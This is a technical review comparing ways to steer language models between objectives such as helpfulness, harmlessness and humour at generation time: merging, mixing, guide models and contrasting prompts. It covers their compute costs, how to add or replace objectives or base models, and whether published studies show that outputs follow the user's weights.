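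Guiding saves the most training when the base model is very large. On the same data, training a 7B guide takes roughly a ninth of the computation of training a 65B specialist. Xu and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both used 7B guides to steer a 65B model. Because training 65B specialists required too much computation, Xu and colleagues did not test merging at that size, and Lin and colleagues tested neither merging nor mixing. Xu and colleagues also stored the frozen model at lower precision to save memory. With two separate 7B guides, generating each token takes as much computation as 1 + 2 × 7/65, or about 1.2, passes through the 65B model, compared with two passes for mixing and one for merging.

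Guiding takes less computation to train than merging, but it adds about 20% overhead to every generated token. As a rule of thumb, full fine-tuning takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every training token, and generation takes about two per parameter for every new token. Training a 65B specialist therefore takes 6 × (65 − 7) = 348 billion more operations per token than training a 7B guide, while running the guide adds 14 billion operations to every generated token. Merging takes less computation overall once the service has generated about 25 times as many tokens as were used to train each specialist. For 10,000 comparisons of 400 tokens each, that is 100 million tokens, or a million responses of 100 tokens. A service with heavy traffic would soon reach that point, provided that it had the hardware to train the specialists.

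## What does it take to add an objective or replace the base model?

Suppose a company runs an assistant on a 7-billion-parameter model, with helpfulness and harmlessness as its objectives, and weights them equally by default. The company later shifts the default towards harmlessness, adds humour as a third objective, drops humour, and then moves to a larger base model.

### New weights

None of the three methods needs training for this change. The company averages the same specialists again if it uses merging, and only changes a setting if it uses mixing or guiding.

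A company that used MODPO instead, with one model per weighting, has to train another model for each new weighting or approximate one. Tsoi and Dönmez tried blending the adapters of the two models trained at the weightings closest to the requested one. Like using the single nearest model, this required no further training but did not reliably match a model trained at the requested weighting.

### A third objective

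To add humour, the company first needs people or an existing reward model to judge which responses are funny. Lin and colleagues took 10,000 examples from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public conversation dataset, and used existing reward models to score the responses for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. A developer may therefore be able to relabel old response pairs instead of collecting new ones.

For merging, the company trains one humour specialist and keeps the two specialists it has. The new specialist must have the same architecture and start from the same checkpoint as the others, so the company needs to have saved that checkpoint. Rame and colleagues note that attempts to merge networks trained from scratch by reordering their neurons have had only moderate success. The company can therefore use another developer's humour model only if it started from the same checkpoint. Adding specialists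 can work well, at least for related objectives. In an image-captioning test with five metrics, averaging the weights of all five specialists gave the best overall balance.

Mixing can use the same humour specialist, and it can also combine models of different sizes if they share a tokenizer. Shi and colleagues mixed a 7B coding model with two 13B models, one specialised in safety and the other in general user preferences. These three models can't be merged because their parameter matrices have different shapes. The table lists the mixture weights in the order coding, safety, general preferences.

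| Model or mixture | Reasoning (BBH) | Mathematics (GSM) | Toxicity (Toxigen, lower is better) | Coding (Codex@1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model, 7B | 49.1 | 33.0 | 5.0 | 41.7 |
| Safety model, 13B | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0 | 26.2 |
| General-preference model, 13B | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
| Mixture 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 55.7 | 48.5 | 0.01 | 22.0 |
| Mixture 0.57, 0.10, 0.33 | 55.0 | 49.0 | 0.63 | 35.4 |
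| Mixture 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 53.0 | 44.0 | 0.58 | 45.1 |

All three mixtures reasoned better than any single model. The last mixture also beat the coding model on every measure, and Shi and colleagues report gains of 7.9% to 33.3% on the three measures other than toxicity. The largest gain, in mathematics, is less impressive because both 13B models did better there on their own. The coding gain of 3.4 points is smaller than the standard error, which is about 4 points for a benchmark of 164 problems. With equal weights, the coding score fell below that of every individual model. A specialist can therefore be added to a mixture without any training, but at a moderate weight the mixture may not gain its skill.

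When each objective has its own guide, the company can add humour by training one more guide and leaving the others unchanged. An autoregressive reward model needs only humour comparisons for training, while a value model needs a humour reward model and a set of base-model responses for that reward model to score.

The new guide may also need rescaling. In Karmakar and colleagues' measurements, the typical spread of a guide's scores among the candidates at each step was 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008 for honesty. They calculate that with equal weights and no correction, the honesty guide would have 8.9% of the influence instead of a third. Their program therefore standardises each guide's scores across the candidates before applying the weights. Without such a step, a company could add a humour guide with a weight of 0.2 and notice no difference.

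### The price of a unified guide

PARM and UniARM use one guide for all objectives, which saves computation during generation but makes it harder to add an objective. In PARM, a linear layer converts the preference weights into part of the guide's adapter. A layer built for two weights has no input for a third. The company could add an input and train only the new connections. For a 7B guide with PARM's usual settings, that means training 1,536 numbers. The new connections could only recombine features that the guide had learned for helpfulness and harmlessness, so they might represent humour poorly.

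The safer choice is to retrain the guide on everything, which is possible only if the company has kept its old comparisons. For UniARM, the company must also score every response pair with all three reward models.

The training adds up if objectives arrive one at a time. If one unit of training is one pass over one objective's comparisons, a company that starts with two objectives and grows to five needs five units with separate guides. PARM needs 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14 units if the company retrains it after each addition. UniARM needs 18 because each of the four runs also includes a batch of overall labels.

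UniARM represents each objective by a text description, so the company could enter a description of humour without adding parameters, but the guide would not have been trained to use it. A guide trained on two objectives has only received weighted averages of their description vectors, which all lie on the line between them, and the vector for humour will generally lie elsewhere. Xie and colleagues suggest testing UniARM on other trade-offs, such as creativity against factual accuracy, but their discussion of limitations does not cover adding an objective to a trained guide.

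In return, joint retraining teaches the guide to handle conflicts between humour and harmlessness, such as a joke that is funny but cruel. As a stopgap, the company could keep its unified guide for the first two objectives and add a separate guide for humour, since both produce log-probabilities that the guiding rule can sum.

Merging has a similar trade-off. Bone Soup trains each specialist on a blend of all the rewards, so adding a reward changes the blend for every specialist. The company could keep the old specialists and add one, but the old ones would not have been trained on the humour reward, so some of the benefit of blending would be lost.

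Retraining for every weighting is still the most expensive option. In steps of 0.1, adding humour means training 55 more models.

### A withdrawn objective

Suppose the company drops humour when the weights are 0.4 for helpfulness, 0.4 for harmlessness and 0.2 for humour. None of the methods needs training for this, but the company has to decide what to do with the 0.2. Rescaling the other weights to 0.5 each makes both objectives 25% stronger. To keep their strength unchanged, the company can give the 0.2 to the base model. In merging, it averages the base model's parameters with those of the two remaining specialists. In mixing, the base model replaces the humour specialist, so the number of forward passes stays the same. GenARM already includes the base model, so the company only has to remove the humour guide.

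With a unified guide, the company sets the humour weight to zero. This is normal use, since 30 of the 36 weightings in Lin and colleagues' three-objective test included a zero weight.

Setting the humour weight to zero does not remove the humour data's effect on the parameters that all objectives share. If the company dropped humour because the labels were faulty or the data licence had expired, it would need to retrain the unified guide. With separate guides or specialists, it can delete the humour model and any merged models that contain it.

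### A new base model

Merging requires the most work when the company moves to a larger base model. The old specialists' task vectors have the wrong dimensions, so the company must train every specialist again from the new checkpoint. It can still use its comparisons, prompts and reward models.

With mixing, the company also needs new specialists to get the full benefit of the new model. If the tokenizers match, it can replace the specialists gradually and mix old and new ones in the meantime, although the old models' weaker knowledge would then affect every answer. It can also keep all the old specialists and use proxy-tuning to apply their learned changes to the new model.

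Guides may not need replacing, depending on how the company trained them. A value model's predictions depend on how one particular base model continues the text. In the earlier example, "You could joke" had a harmlessness value of 0 because half of the continuations were friendly and half were cruel. If 90% of the new model's continuations are friendly, the correct value is 1.6, and the old value model will discourage a token that has become fairly safe.

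In practice, the error may be tolerable. Mudgal and colleagues report that their value model also helped a base model it had not been trained on. Guidance depends on the differences between tokens' values, so an outdated value model can still help if it ranks the tokens correctly. The company should test its old value models before training new ones. If the old ones fail, the company will need new training data from the new base model but no new human judgements.

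An autoregressive reward model should transfer better to a new base model, because it learns which text people prefer regardless of which model wrote it. This allows a small reward model to steer a much larger base model, which is called weak-to-strong guidance.

Xu and colleagues trained a single 7B guide on UltraFeedback comparisons and used it with all three sizes of Tulu 2, a family of open models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They compared each guided model with a version of the same model that had been trained with DPO. On the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, a test of general response quality, the guided 7B model beat its DPO version, and the guided 13B model nearly matched its own. At 70B, guidance produced more than 70% of DPO's improvement. The guide helped at every size, but it did less well relative to DPO as the base model grew. At every size, it also did better than generating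 16 responses and keeping the one that an ordinary 7B reward model scored highest.

This test covered only general quality. For helpfulness and harmlessness together, Xie and colleagues used guides trained from Alpaca-7B to steer both that model and Alpaca-65B:

| Guide | Hypervolume, 7B base | Hypervolume, 65B base | Mean inner product, 7B base | Mean inner product, 65B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
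| GenARM | 97.7 | 111.7 | 1.78 | 1.99 |
| PARM | 109.0 | 120.9 | 2.75 | 3.52 |
| UniARM | 129.2 | 131.8 | 3.58 | 3.76 |

Both measures rose for every guide, so the guides could still control the balance between objectives on the larger model. Part of the rise may not be due to the guides, since the larger model may simply write better answers and the table has no scores for the unguided models. Small specialists can also steer the large model. In Lin and colleagues' version of the 65B test, the proxy-tuned mixture had a lower hypervolume than GenARM (96.6 against 114.8) but a higher mean inner product (2.94 against 1.81).

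In all these tests, the guide and the base model came from the same family and shared a tokenizer. If the company switches to a family with a different tokenizer, it must retrain any guide that scores individual tokens, though it can reuse the same comparisons. An ordinary reward model does not need retraining for this reason, because the finished text can be converted to its own tokens before scoring.

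### Changing only the prompts

*Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability* (Fu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) introduces MCA, a method that doesn't require training specialists or guides. For each objective, MCA uses an expert prompt that encourages it and an adversarial prompt that discourages it.

To create the humour prompts, the company's model writes several answers to each question in a set, and a reward model ranks them. The program then gives the company's model the funniest answers as examples to imitate, and does the same with the least funny. It keeps the best and worst answers and repeats the process. In a test with helpfulness, the rewards levelled off after three rounds. Finally, a commercial model such as GPT-4 compares the best and worst answers and writes an instruction for each kind.

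To generate each token, the model runs once with each prompt. If a candidate token has a probability of 0.3 with the expert prompt and 0.1 with the adversarial one, its ratio is 3. The program averages these ratios across objectives using the preference weights, then rescales the results into probabilities. It excludes tokens that are much less likely than the top choice. Three objectives, each with two prompts, require six passes per token through the same model.

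The method avoids training only if a suitable reward model already exists, and Fu and colleagues had to train two for one of their datasets. The benefit also varies by model. On HH-RLHF, the prompts raised the helpfulness reward of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, from 1.43 to 1.76, close to the 1.85 that PPO achieved. For Llama-2-7B, they raised it from 0.47 to 1.03, while PPO reached 2.68. Prompts are therefore an easy way to try out a new objective, but training a specialist model can raise the reward much more.

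The table shows what each change requires. In every case, the company can keep its comparisons, training prompts and reward models.

| Method | New weights | Third objective | Withdrawn objective | New base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining (MODPO) | Train a model for each new weighting | Train a model for every weighting that includes it | Keep only the models that gave it no weight | Retrain all models |
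| Merging | Average again | Train one specialist from the same checkpoint | Average again without it | Retrain all specialists |
| Mixing | Change a setting | Train or obtain one specialist with the same tokenizer | Remove the specialist | Retrain all specialists, or reuse old ones if the tokenizer matches |
| Guiding, separate reward models | Change a setting | Train one guide on comparisons | Remove the guide | Keep the guides if the tokenizer matches |
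| Guiding, value models | Change a setting | Train one value model on scored responses from the base model | Remove the value model | Test the old value models and retrain if necessary |
| Guiding, unified guide | Change a setting | Retrain on data for all objectives | Set its weight to zero, or retrain to remove its influence | Keep the guide if the tokenizer matches |
| Contrasting prompts (MCA) | Change a setting | Write two prompts with the help of a reward model | Remove the prompts | Test the old prompts and rewrite if necessary |

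## Does the output follow the weights a user sets?

Guiding, mixing and merging all let a user change the preference weights without training, but this is useful only if the answers change to match. *One Model for All* (2026) uses the term controllability to mean that a model's behaviour varies systematically with the stated preferences and its output is consistent with them. A method can offer an excellent range of trade-offs and still lack controllability if a request for one trade-off produces another.

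Common measures such as hypervolume and expected utility can fail to show whether the output follows the weights. The four invented results in the first section have a hypervolume of 15 even when they come out in reverse order. Their expected utility is 4.35 in either order, because for each weighting the measure uses the best of all the results instead of the one that weighting produced.

In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play three video games to show how far such measures can mislead. One kind of agent took preference weights as input, and two other kinds ignored them. In a battle-arena game, an agent that ignored the weights had a hypervolume of 1.33, against 0.37 for the agent that used them. In Snake, the figures were 1.17 and 1.02. The agent that used the weights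 had the largest hypervolume only in Tetris.

One proposed measure is the rank correlation, for each objective, between its weight and the reward achieved. It is 1 if the reward always rises with the weight and −1 if it always falls. In Tetris, the correlations for the three objectives were between 0.70 and 0.87. In Snake, one was 0.96 and another was −0.66, so raising that objective's weight tended to lower its reward. In *Merge and Guide*, Xie and colleagues similarly score control by whether the rewards follow the order of the weights.

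Rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the change. A model whose helpfulness rose from 4.00 to 4.01 over the whole range of weights could have a perfect correlation, so a developer also needs to know how much the scores change.

### Scores on different scales

In guiding, a weight can have little effect simply because one objective's scores vary less than another's. Let s_k(c) be objective k's score for candidate c, and σ_k the standard deviation of its scores across the candidates. If z_k(c) is the number of standard deviations by which the candidate's score exceeds the average, the combined score is

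$$\sum_k w_k\,s_k(c)\;=\;\text{constant}+\sum_k (w_k\,\sigma_k)\,z_k(c)$$

The constant is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect the choice. Each objective's influence is therefore proportional to w_k σ_k, not to w_k.

For the Swiss-Knife spreads given earlier (0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008 for honesty), Karmakar and colleagues calculate that equal weights give influence shares of 52%, 39% and 9%. To give the objectives equal influence, a user would have to measure the spreads and set the weights to about 0.12, 0.16 and 0.72.

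Suppose candidate A scores 0.0020 higher than candidate B for harmlessness, and B scores 0.0016 higher than A for honesty. With equal weights, A wins on the raw scores. But if the program standardises the scores first, B wins, because its advantage is 2 standard deviations and A's is 0.4.

Swiss-Knife standardises each objective's scores by subtracting the seven candidates' mean score and dividing by the standard deviation. Karmakar and colleagues prove that, as a result, multiplying an objective's raw scores by a positive constant or adding a constant to them does not change the ranking.

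Standardising also removes information about how much the candidates differ. If all seven are almost equally honest, their tiny differences count as much as large differences would at another step. Correlated objectives complicate the weighting further. If helpfulness and honesty ranked the candidates identically, equal weights on three objectives would give their shared ranking two thirds of the influence.

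Mixing and merging have a similar problem. A specialist that moved further from the base model during training has more influence at the same weight, because its log-ratios are larger and its task vector usually is too.

### The Swiss-Knife experiment

In Swiss-Knife, a small model drafts candidates and one adapter per objective scores them. The program then compares the candidates in pairs in a five-round tournament, where a candidate's chance of beating another depends on the difference between their scores and on how uncertain the adapters' predictions are. Half of each match score comes from the adapters and half from the likelihood the drafting model assigns to the text. After the tournament, the program samples a winner using both the tournament ratings and the adapters' scores.

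Karmakar and colleagues tested six methods at seven weightings: all the weight on one objective, equal weights on two, and equal weights on all three. They ran each method on 120 prompts per weighting, and a 32-billion-parameter model judged the answers. A method's balanced score is the harmonic mean of quality, safety and honesty, which is low if any of the three is low. Its swing is the gap between its highest and lowest balanced scores across the seven weightings.

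| Method | Quality | Safety | Honesty | Balanced score | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss-Knife | 0.800 | 0.964 | 0.677 | 0.797 | 0.028 |
| Frozen model alone | 0.696 | 0.975 | 0.651 | 0.750 | 0.030 |
| Best of seven responses | 0.674 | 0.977 | 0.651 | 0.742 | 0.022 |
| Merging | 0.650 | 0.964 | 0.602 | 0.708 | 0.220 |
| ARGS | 0.607 | 0.972 | 0.586 | 0.685 | 0.035 |
| Mixing (MOD) | 0.348 | 0.991 | 0.410 | 0.474 | 0.048 |

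Swiss-Knife had the highest balanced score at every weighting. Some of its lead may come from its instruction-tuned drafting model, which writes all of its text. The comparison does not include the drafting model on its own, and the frozen model in the table is a different model with 7 billion parameters.

The frozen model does not use the user's weights, so its swing of 0.030 shows how much the scores vary by chance. Only merging has a clearly larger swing. Karmakar and colleagues treat this swing as a weakness because, with all the weight on harmlessness, merging's safety score was 0.998 but its quality fell to 0.408. However, that setting gave helpfulness no weight. A balanced score is a poor measure of control because it penalises a method for following an extreme setting.

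### Did the weights have any effect?

Karmakar and colleagues report that Swiss-Knife's output followed the user's weights only weakly. Across the three objectives, the rank correlation between weights and scores was 0.21, which is not statistically significant. The honesty score was 0.649 with all the weight on honesty, but higher, at 0.694, with no weight on honesty and the weight split between helpfulness and harmlessness.

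The paper's separate correlations for safety (−0.09) and honesty (0.47) seem to contain a mistake. The published scores reproduce them only by pairing safety with the honesty weight and honesty with the harmlessness weight. Pairing each score with its own weight gives these correlations:

| Method | Quality | Safety | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model alone | 0.45 | 0.29 | −0.62 |
| Swiss-Knife | 0.21 | 0.67 | about −0.1 |
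| Merging | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Mixing (MOD) | 0.81 | 0.43 | −0.15 |

With only seven weightings, a correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant, and the frozen model's figures show how large a correlation can be by chance. Swiss-Knife's safety score may have followed its weight, but the evidence is weak. Merging's correlation for safety is convincing. Mixing's correlation for quality also passes the threshold, but its quality score changed by only 0.037, less than the frozen model's 0.049.

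Swiss-Knife's settings may explain much of its weak steering. The program divides the final scores by a temperature of 8, which makes its choice fairly random. If the seven candidates' scores are evenly spaced and the tournament agrees with the adapters, the best candidate has about a 23% chance of being chosen, compared with 14% for a random choice. Karmakar and colleagues tuned the method for each objective separately and then averaged the settings, so they did not tune it to respond to the weights. A lower temperature would probably give users more control, but it might make the text worse.

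### How much did standardising help?

Karmakar and colleagues repeated the experiment on half the prompts, without standardisation. Averaged over individual responses, the balanced score fell from 0.741 to 0.524. Honesty fell by 0.246 and quality by 0.196, while safety did not change significantly. They note that the influence shares predict this order, since honesty had the smallest share and harmlessness the largest.

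The single-objective weightings provide a test of this explanation. When all the weight is on one objective, only one adapter's score counts, so differences in scale between the adapters cannot affect the output.

| Weighting | With standardisation | Without | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on helpfulness | 0.783 | 0.557 | 0.226 |
| All on honesty | 0.780 | 0.573 | 0.207 |
| All on harmlessness | 0.800 | 0.626 | 0.174 |
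| Average of the four mixed weightings | 0.804 | 0.585 | 0.219 |

The loss was almost as large with one objective as with several, so unequal influence between objectives cannot be the main cause. (The scores with standardisation come from all 120 prompts, but a difference in prompts is unlikely to account for losses this large.)

A more likely cause is that switching off standardisation also changed the balance between the adapters and the tournament. The tournament ratings normally count about as much as the adapters' scores in the final choice. Without standardisation, they counted 524 times as much, so the adapters had almost no direct influence. Karmakar and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not separate the two effects. The mathematical argument for standardising scores still holds, but the experiment does not show how much harm unequal scales do in practice.

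### Checking the mixing baseline

The single-objective weightings also provide a test of the mixing and merging results. With all the weight on helpfulness, the mixing formula reduces to the helpfulness specialist's own probabilities, and the merged parameters are that specialist's parameters. Both methods should therefore behave identically, apart from random variation in sampling. In Karmakar and colleagues' results, they do not:

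| All weight on | Mixing, balanced score | Merging, balanced score |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.494 | 0.688 |
| Honesty | 0.458 | 0.720 |
| Harmlessness | 0.473 | 0.543 |

Both methods are listed with the same sampling temperature and the same cut-off for unlikely tokens, so these settings cannot explain the gap. The program's implementation of mixing must have differed in some other way. The mixed model also refused 67% of prompts, compared with 30% for the frozen model, and its scores were about the same at every weighting.

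One possible cause is β, which Karmakar and colleagues set to 0.1 for mixing. With a KL penalty, β cancels out of the mixing rule, and Shi and colleagues' code for that case adds the weighted log-probabilities. If a program also multiplied the sum by 0.1, a token that should be 10,000 times as likely as another would be only 2.5 times as likely. Whatever the cause, mixing's last place in this study is weak evidence against the method.

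Shi and colleagues' own experiment shows much better control. They trained Llama-2-7B specialists for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour and tested 13 weightings, using a single result for both methods wherever one objective had all the weight. Their published scores give the following rank correlations between weight and reward:

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|
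| Mixing | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Merging | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Each reward depends on its own weight and on how the user divides the rest, so a correlation of 1 is not a realistic goal. For example, the humour specialist scored much higher on harmlessness than the helpfulness specialist (0.45 against −1.15), so moving weight from helpfulness to humour also makes answers more harmless. The rewards come from the same kind of reward models that guided the training, which makes control easier to detect than it would be with an independent judge.

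With equal weights, the two methods reached different compromises. Mixing scored 0.15 for helpfulness, 0.50 for harmlessness and 0.67 for humour, while merging scored 0.49, 0.22 and 0.46. If the worst specialist's score on each objective is 0% and the best specialist's is 100%, mixing reached 36%, 60% and 53%, and merging reached 48%, 49% and 43%. Merging was more even, but mixing had the higher average reward, which is the target that equal weights set. A user who expects equal weights to produce equal progress on every objective may still find merging more faithful.

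### Choosing merging coefficients

Merging has another source of error because the best coefficients λ may differ from the preference weights w, as the example with quadratic rewards showed. Setting λ = w worked well in the captioning test by Rame and colleagues, but Shi and colleagues argue that the relationship between λ and w can be complicated and that setting them equal can give poor results.

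A larger captioning test supports that warning. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) studies a method that infers a persona's reward weights and uses them directly as merging coefficients. For each set of inferred weights, the researchers compared the merged model with 42 alternatives: 21 individual specialists, one equal average and 20 random merges. In 125 of 126 cases, at least one alternative had a higher weighted reward. With so many alternatives, the best one may sometimes have won by only a small margin or by chance. The comparison also used the inferred reward, not the persona's judgement of the captions.

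The best coefficients can also change from one prompt to the next. If a user weights helpfulness and harmlessness equally and asks for a recipe, almost any answer will be harmless, so the coefficients can favour the helpfulness specialist. A dangerous question requires more of the harmlessness specialist. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) estimates the possible gain by trying many coefficients on each prompt and keeping the best. With weights of 0.4, 0 and 0.6, this raised the weighted reward by 7.3% on an assistant task and 19.2% on summarisation, compared with setting the coefficients equal to the weights (λ = w). These are upper limits, because the test chose the coefficients after seeing the rewards, while a real system would have to predict them from the prompt.

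A developer can instead calculate λ from the way the specialists were trained. *Bone Soups* (2025) does this for specialists that each learn from a blend of rewards. Let each column of a matrix B contain one specialist's training weights. The method chooses λ so that the blends add up to the user's weights:

$$B\lambda=w,\qquad \lambda=B^{-1}w$$

Suppose one specialist was trained with reward weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and the other with the reverse. For a user who wants 0.6 and 0.4, the merging coefficients are 2/3 and 1/3, since 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6. Using 0.6 and 0.4 as the coefficients would give reward weights of 0.56 and 0.44. The calculation corrects for the training weights but still assumes that averaging the parameters has the same effect as averaging the rewards.

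### Negative weights

For a user who wants only helpfulness, the same formula gives coefficients of 4/3 and −1/3. This puts the merged model outside the segment between the two specialists, where neither of the hypotheses behind merging applies.

When Shi and colleagues tested much larger negative weights, mixing stayed coherent while merging produced only repeated tokens. Mixing also continued to follow the harmlessness weight well outside the normal range. As the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness went from 1 and 0 to 5 and −4, the harmlessness score fell at every step, from −8.26 to −14.88. The helpfulness score rose from 7.28 to a peak of 8.68, then fell to 7.49 at the most extreme setting.

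Merging is more fragile because large coefficients of opposite sign magnify the difference between the specialists' parameters, and the network's response to such a large change is far from linear. The coefficients of 4/3 and −1/3 are milder than any of these, but a developer should still test the merged model before letting users choose from that end of the range.

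## Which method has scored best in direct comparisons?

Guiding methods have the highest published scores, and mixing has usually beaten merging. It is less clear whether guiding beats mixing, because studies that ran the same methods ranked them differently. In each study, the adjustable method that scored best overall was the one the researchers had developed themselves.

### Mixing and merging the same specialists

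Mixing and merging are the easiest methods to compare fairly, since both can use the same specialists. Shi and colleagues tested them on Reddit summaries, a general assistant task and a safety task. For the summaries, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the task and then used PPO to train one specialist for summary quality and another for faithfulness to the post. They scored both methods at eleven weightings on 2,000 prompts. Mixing generally gave better trade-offs than both merging and MORLHF, which retrains the model for every weighting.

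Mixing can beat retraining because even a perfectly retrained model is optimal for its weighted reward minus the KL penalty, and the comparison counted only the rewards. The retrained models may also have fallen short of that optimum, since the researchers stopped each PPO run after 100 batches.

The assistant task used specialists for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Mixing clearly beat merging on every pair of objectives, but retraining beat mixing on harmlessness and humour. Shi and colleagues also compared mixing and merging on all three objectives together, at ten weightings that gave every objective some weight. The table lists the weighted rewards. Its last column, calculated from the specialists' published scores, gives the reward from using only the best specialist for each weighting.

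| Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness, humour) | Mixing | Merging | Best single specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.18 | 1.35 (humour) |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.05 (humour) |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.81 (humour) |
| 1/3 each | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.66 (humour) |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.70 (humour) |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.46 (humour) |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.27 (harmlessness) |
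| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.93 (harmlessness) |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.83 (helpfulness) |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.19 | 1.27 | 1.37 (helpfulness) |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.94 |

Mixing scored higher at seven weightings, and merging scored higher at three, including both that put most of the weight on helpfulness. Shi and colleagues report a 12.8% improvement for mixing, based on scores of 0.44 and 0.39 at equal weights. The percentage means little because these rewards have no natural zero. Adding 1 to every reward would not change any comparison between responses, but it would reduce the improvement to 3.6% (1.44 against 1.39).

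At every weighting, one specialist on its own scored higher than both mixing and merging. With equal weights, the humour specialist reached 0.66, partly because its answers were also fairly harmless. Mixing and merging are meant to give up some reward to stay close to the base model, so their lower scores do not mean that they failed.

A simplified case shows the size of this effect. If the rewards are uncorrelated and equally variable, and the tuned models stay near the base model, the ideal mixture gains weighted reward in proportion to the sum of the squared weights. Each specialist gains in proportion to its reward's weight. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the ideal mixture gains 0.66 units and the helpfulness specialist gains 0.8. But the mixture's KL divergence from the base model is only 66% of the specialist's.

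A fairer test would compare methods at the same distance from the base model. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that higher rewards alone do not prove that a method is better. They could not directly measure this distance for the mixed model, so they offered sample responses as evidence that it had not drifted far.

The safety task was to balance helpfulness and harmlessness in Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-7B. The specialists learned from labelled response pairs through DPO, with either the KL penalty or one of three alternatives to it. On 200 prompts, mixing again generally beat merging, but MODPO, which requires retraining for each weighting of the objectives, did slightly better than mixing.

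### Guiding on a shared safety test

Later studies compared guiding methods on a similar safety task. Lin and colleagues (PARM), Xie and colleagues (UniARM), and Chen and colleagues (CAGE) all started from Alpaca-7B and PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, a dataset of response pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They scored the answers with two reward models from the group that released the dataset. CAGE is the guiding method that models each objective as a player in a game that chooses how much of its influence to use.

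| Method | PARM study, hypervolume | PARM study, mean inner product | UniARM study, hypervolume | UniARM study, mean inner product | CAGE study, hypervolume | CAGE study, mean inner product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 69.8 | 1.40 | 68.5 | 1.61 | – | – |
| Mixing (MOD) | 90.0 | 2.15 | 88.7 | 2.36 | 114.1 | 0.513 |
| GenARM | 99.3 | 0.80 | 97.7 | 1.78 | 110.7 | 0.506 |
| PARM | 113.4 | 2.59 | 109.0 | 2.75 | 102.6 | 0.502 |
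| UniARM | – | – | 129.2 | 3.58 | – | – |
| CAGE | – | – | – | – | 261.3 | 0.795 |

The hypervolumes can be compared only within a study because they depend on a reference point, which neither Xie and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues state. CAGE's hypervolume of 261.3 therefore does not show that it is twice as good as UniARM, and no study in the table tested both methods.

Mixing beat merging on both measures in the two studies that tested both methods. When one objective has all the weight, both methods reduce to the model specialized for that objective, so the gap of about 20 in hypervolume must come almost entirely from the weightings in between.

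In the PARM and UniARM studies, GenARM had a higher hypervolume than mixing aligned models but a lower mean inner product. Its results covered a good range of trade-offs but matched the requested weights less well. Developers might therefore prefer GenARM if they pick one setting after seeing the results, or mixing if they let users set the weights.

The mean inner product needs no reference point, so the same method should get similar values in different studies. GenARM scored 0.80 in one study and 1.78 in another, although both used the same training settings for it. The main stated difference was the maximum answer length, which was 1,024 tokens in the PARM study and 512 in the UniARM study. This difference of 0.98 in GenARM's score is larger than UniARM's lead of 0.83 over PARM, and the tables give no error margins. The CAGE study's values are much lower for every method, probably because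 Chen and colleagues scaled the rewards differently.

CAGE improved hypervolume by 129% and mean inner product by 55% over mixing, the next-best method. Chen and colleagues report improvements of more than 200% and 150%, respectively, but those figures seem to be CAGE's scores as a percentage of the other methods' scores.

Percentage gains in hypervolume also depend on the reference point. Suppose one method scores 2 on both objectives and another scores 3 on both. Measured from (0, 0), the areas are 4 and 9, a gain of 125%. Measured from (−10, −10), they are 144 and 169, a gain of 17%.

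### Why the rankings differ

Researchers have an obvious interest in how their own method performs, but less interest in the order of its rivals. Leaving out each team's own method gives a more neutral set of results:

| Pair | PARM study | UniARM study | CAGE study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing and merging | Mixing better on both measures | Mixing better on both measures | Not tested |
| Mixing and GenARM | GenARM better on hypervolume, mixing on mean inner product | GenARM better on hypervolume, mixing on mean inner product | Mixing slightly better on both measures |
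| PARM and GenARM | Own method | PARM better on both measures | GenARM better on both measures |
| PARM and mixing | Own method | PARM better on both measures | Mixing better on both measures |

The only consistent result is that mixing scores higher than merging. The two studies that found this are not fully independent, because Xie and colleagues reused most of Lin and colleagues' settings. Karmakar and colleagues found that merging scored higher than mixing, and that their own method, Swiss-Knife, scored higher than both, but their mixing baseline probably contained an error.

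Differences in training the specialists may explain part of the disagreement. Lin and colleagues and Xie and colleagues used DPO with β = 0.01, while Chen and colleagues used 0.1, the value from the original mixing study. A smaller β encourages a specialist to depart further from the base model. In theory the departure is ten times as strong at 0.01 as at 0.1, though real training stops well before that point. Larger changes could make the specialists worse and would be especially bad for merging, which becomes less reliable as specialists move apart.

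A training constant of 0.01 means something different for GenARM and PARM, because their loss does not compare the guide with the base model. Using the same constant for every method therefore does not train them equivalently.

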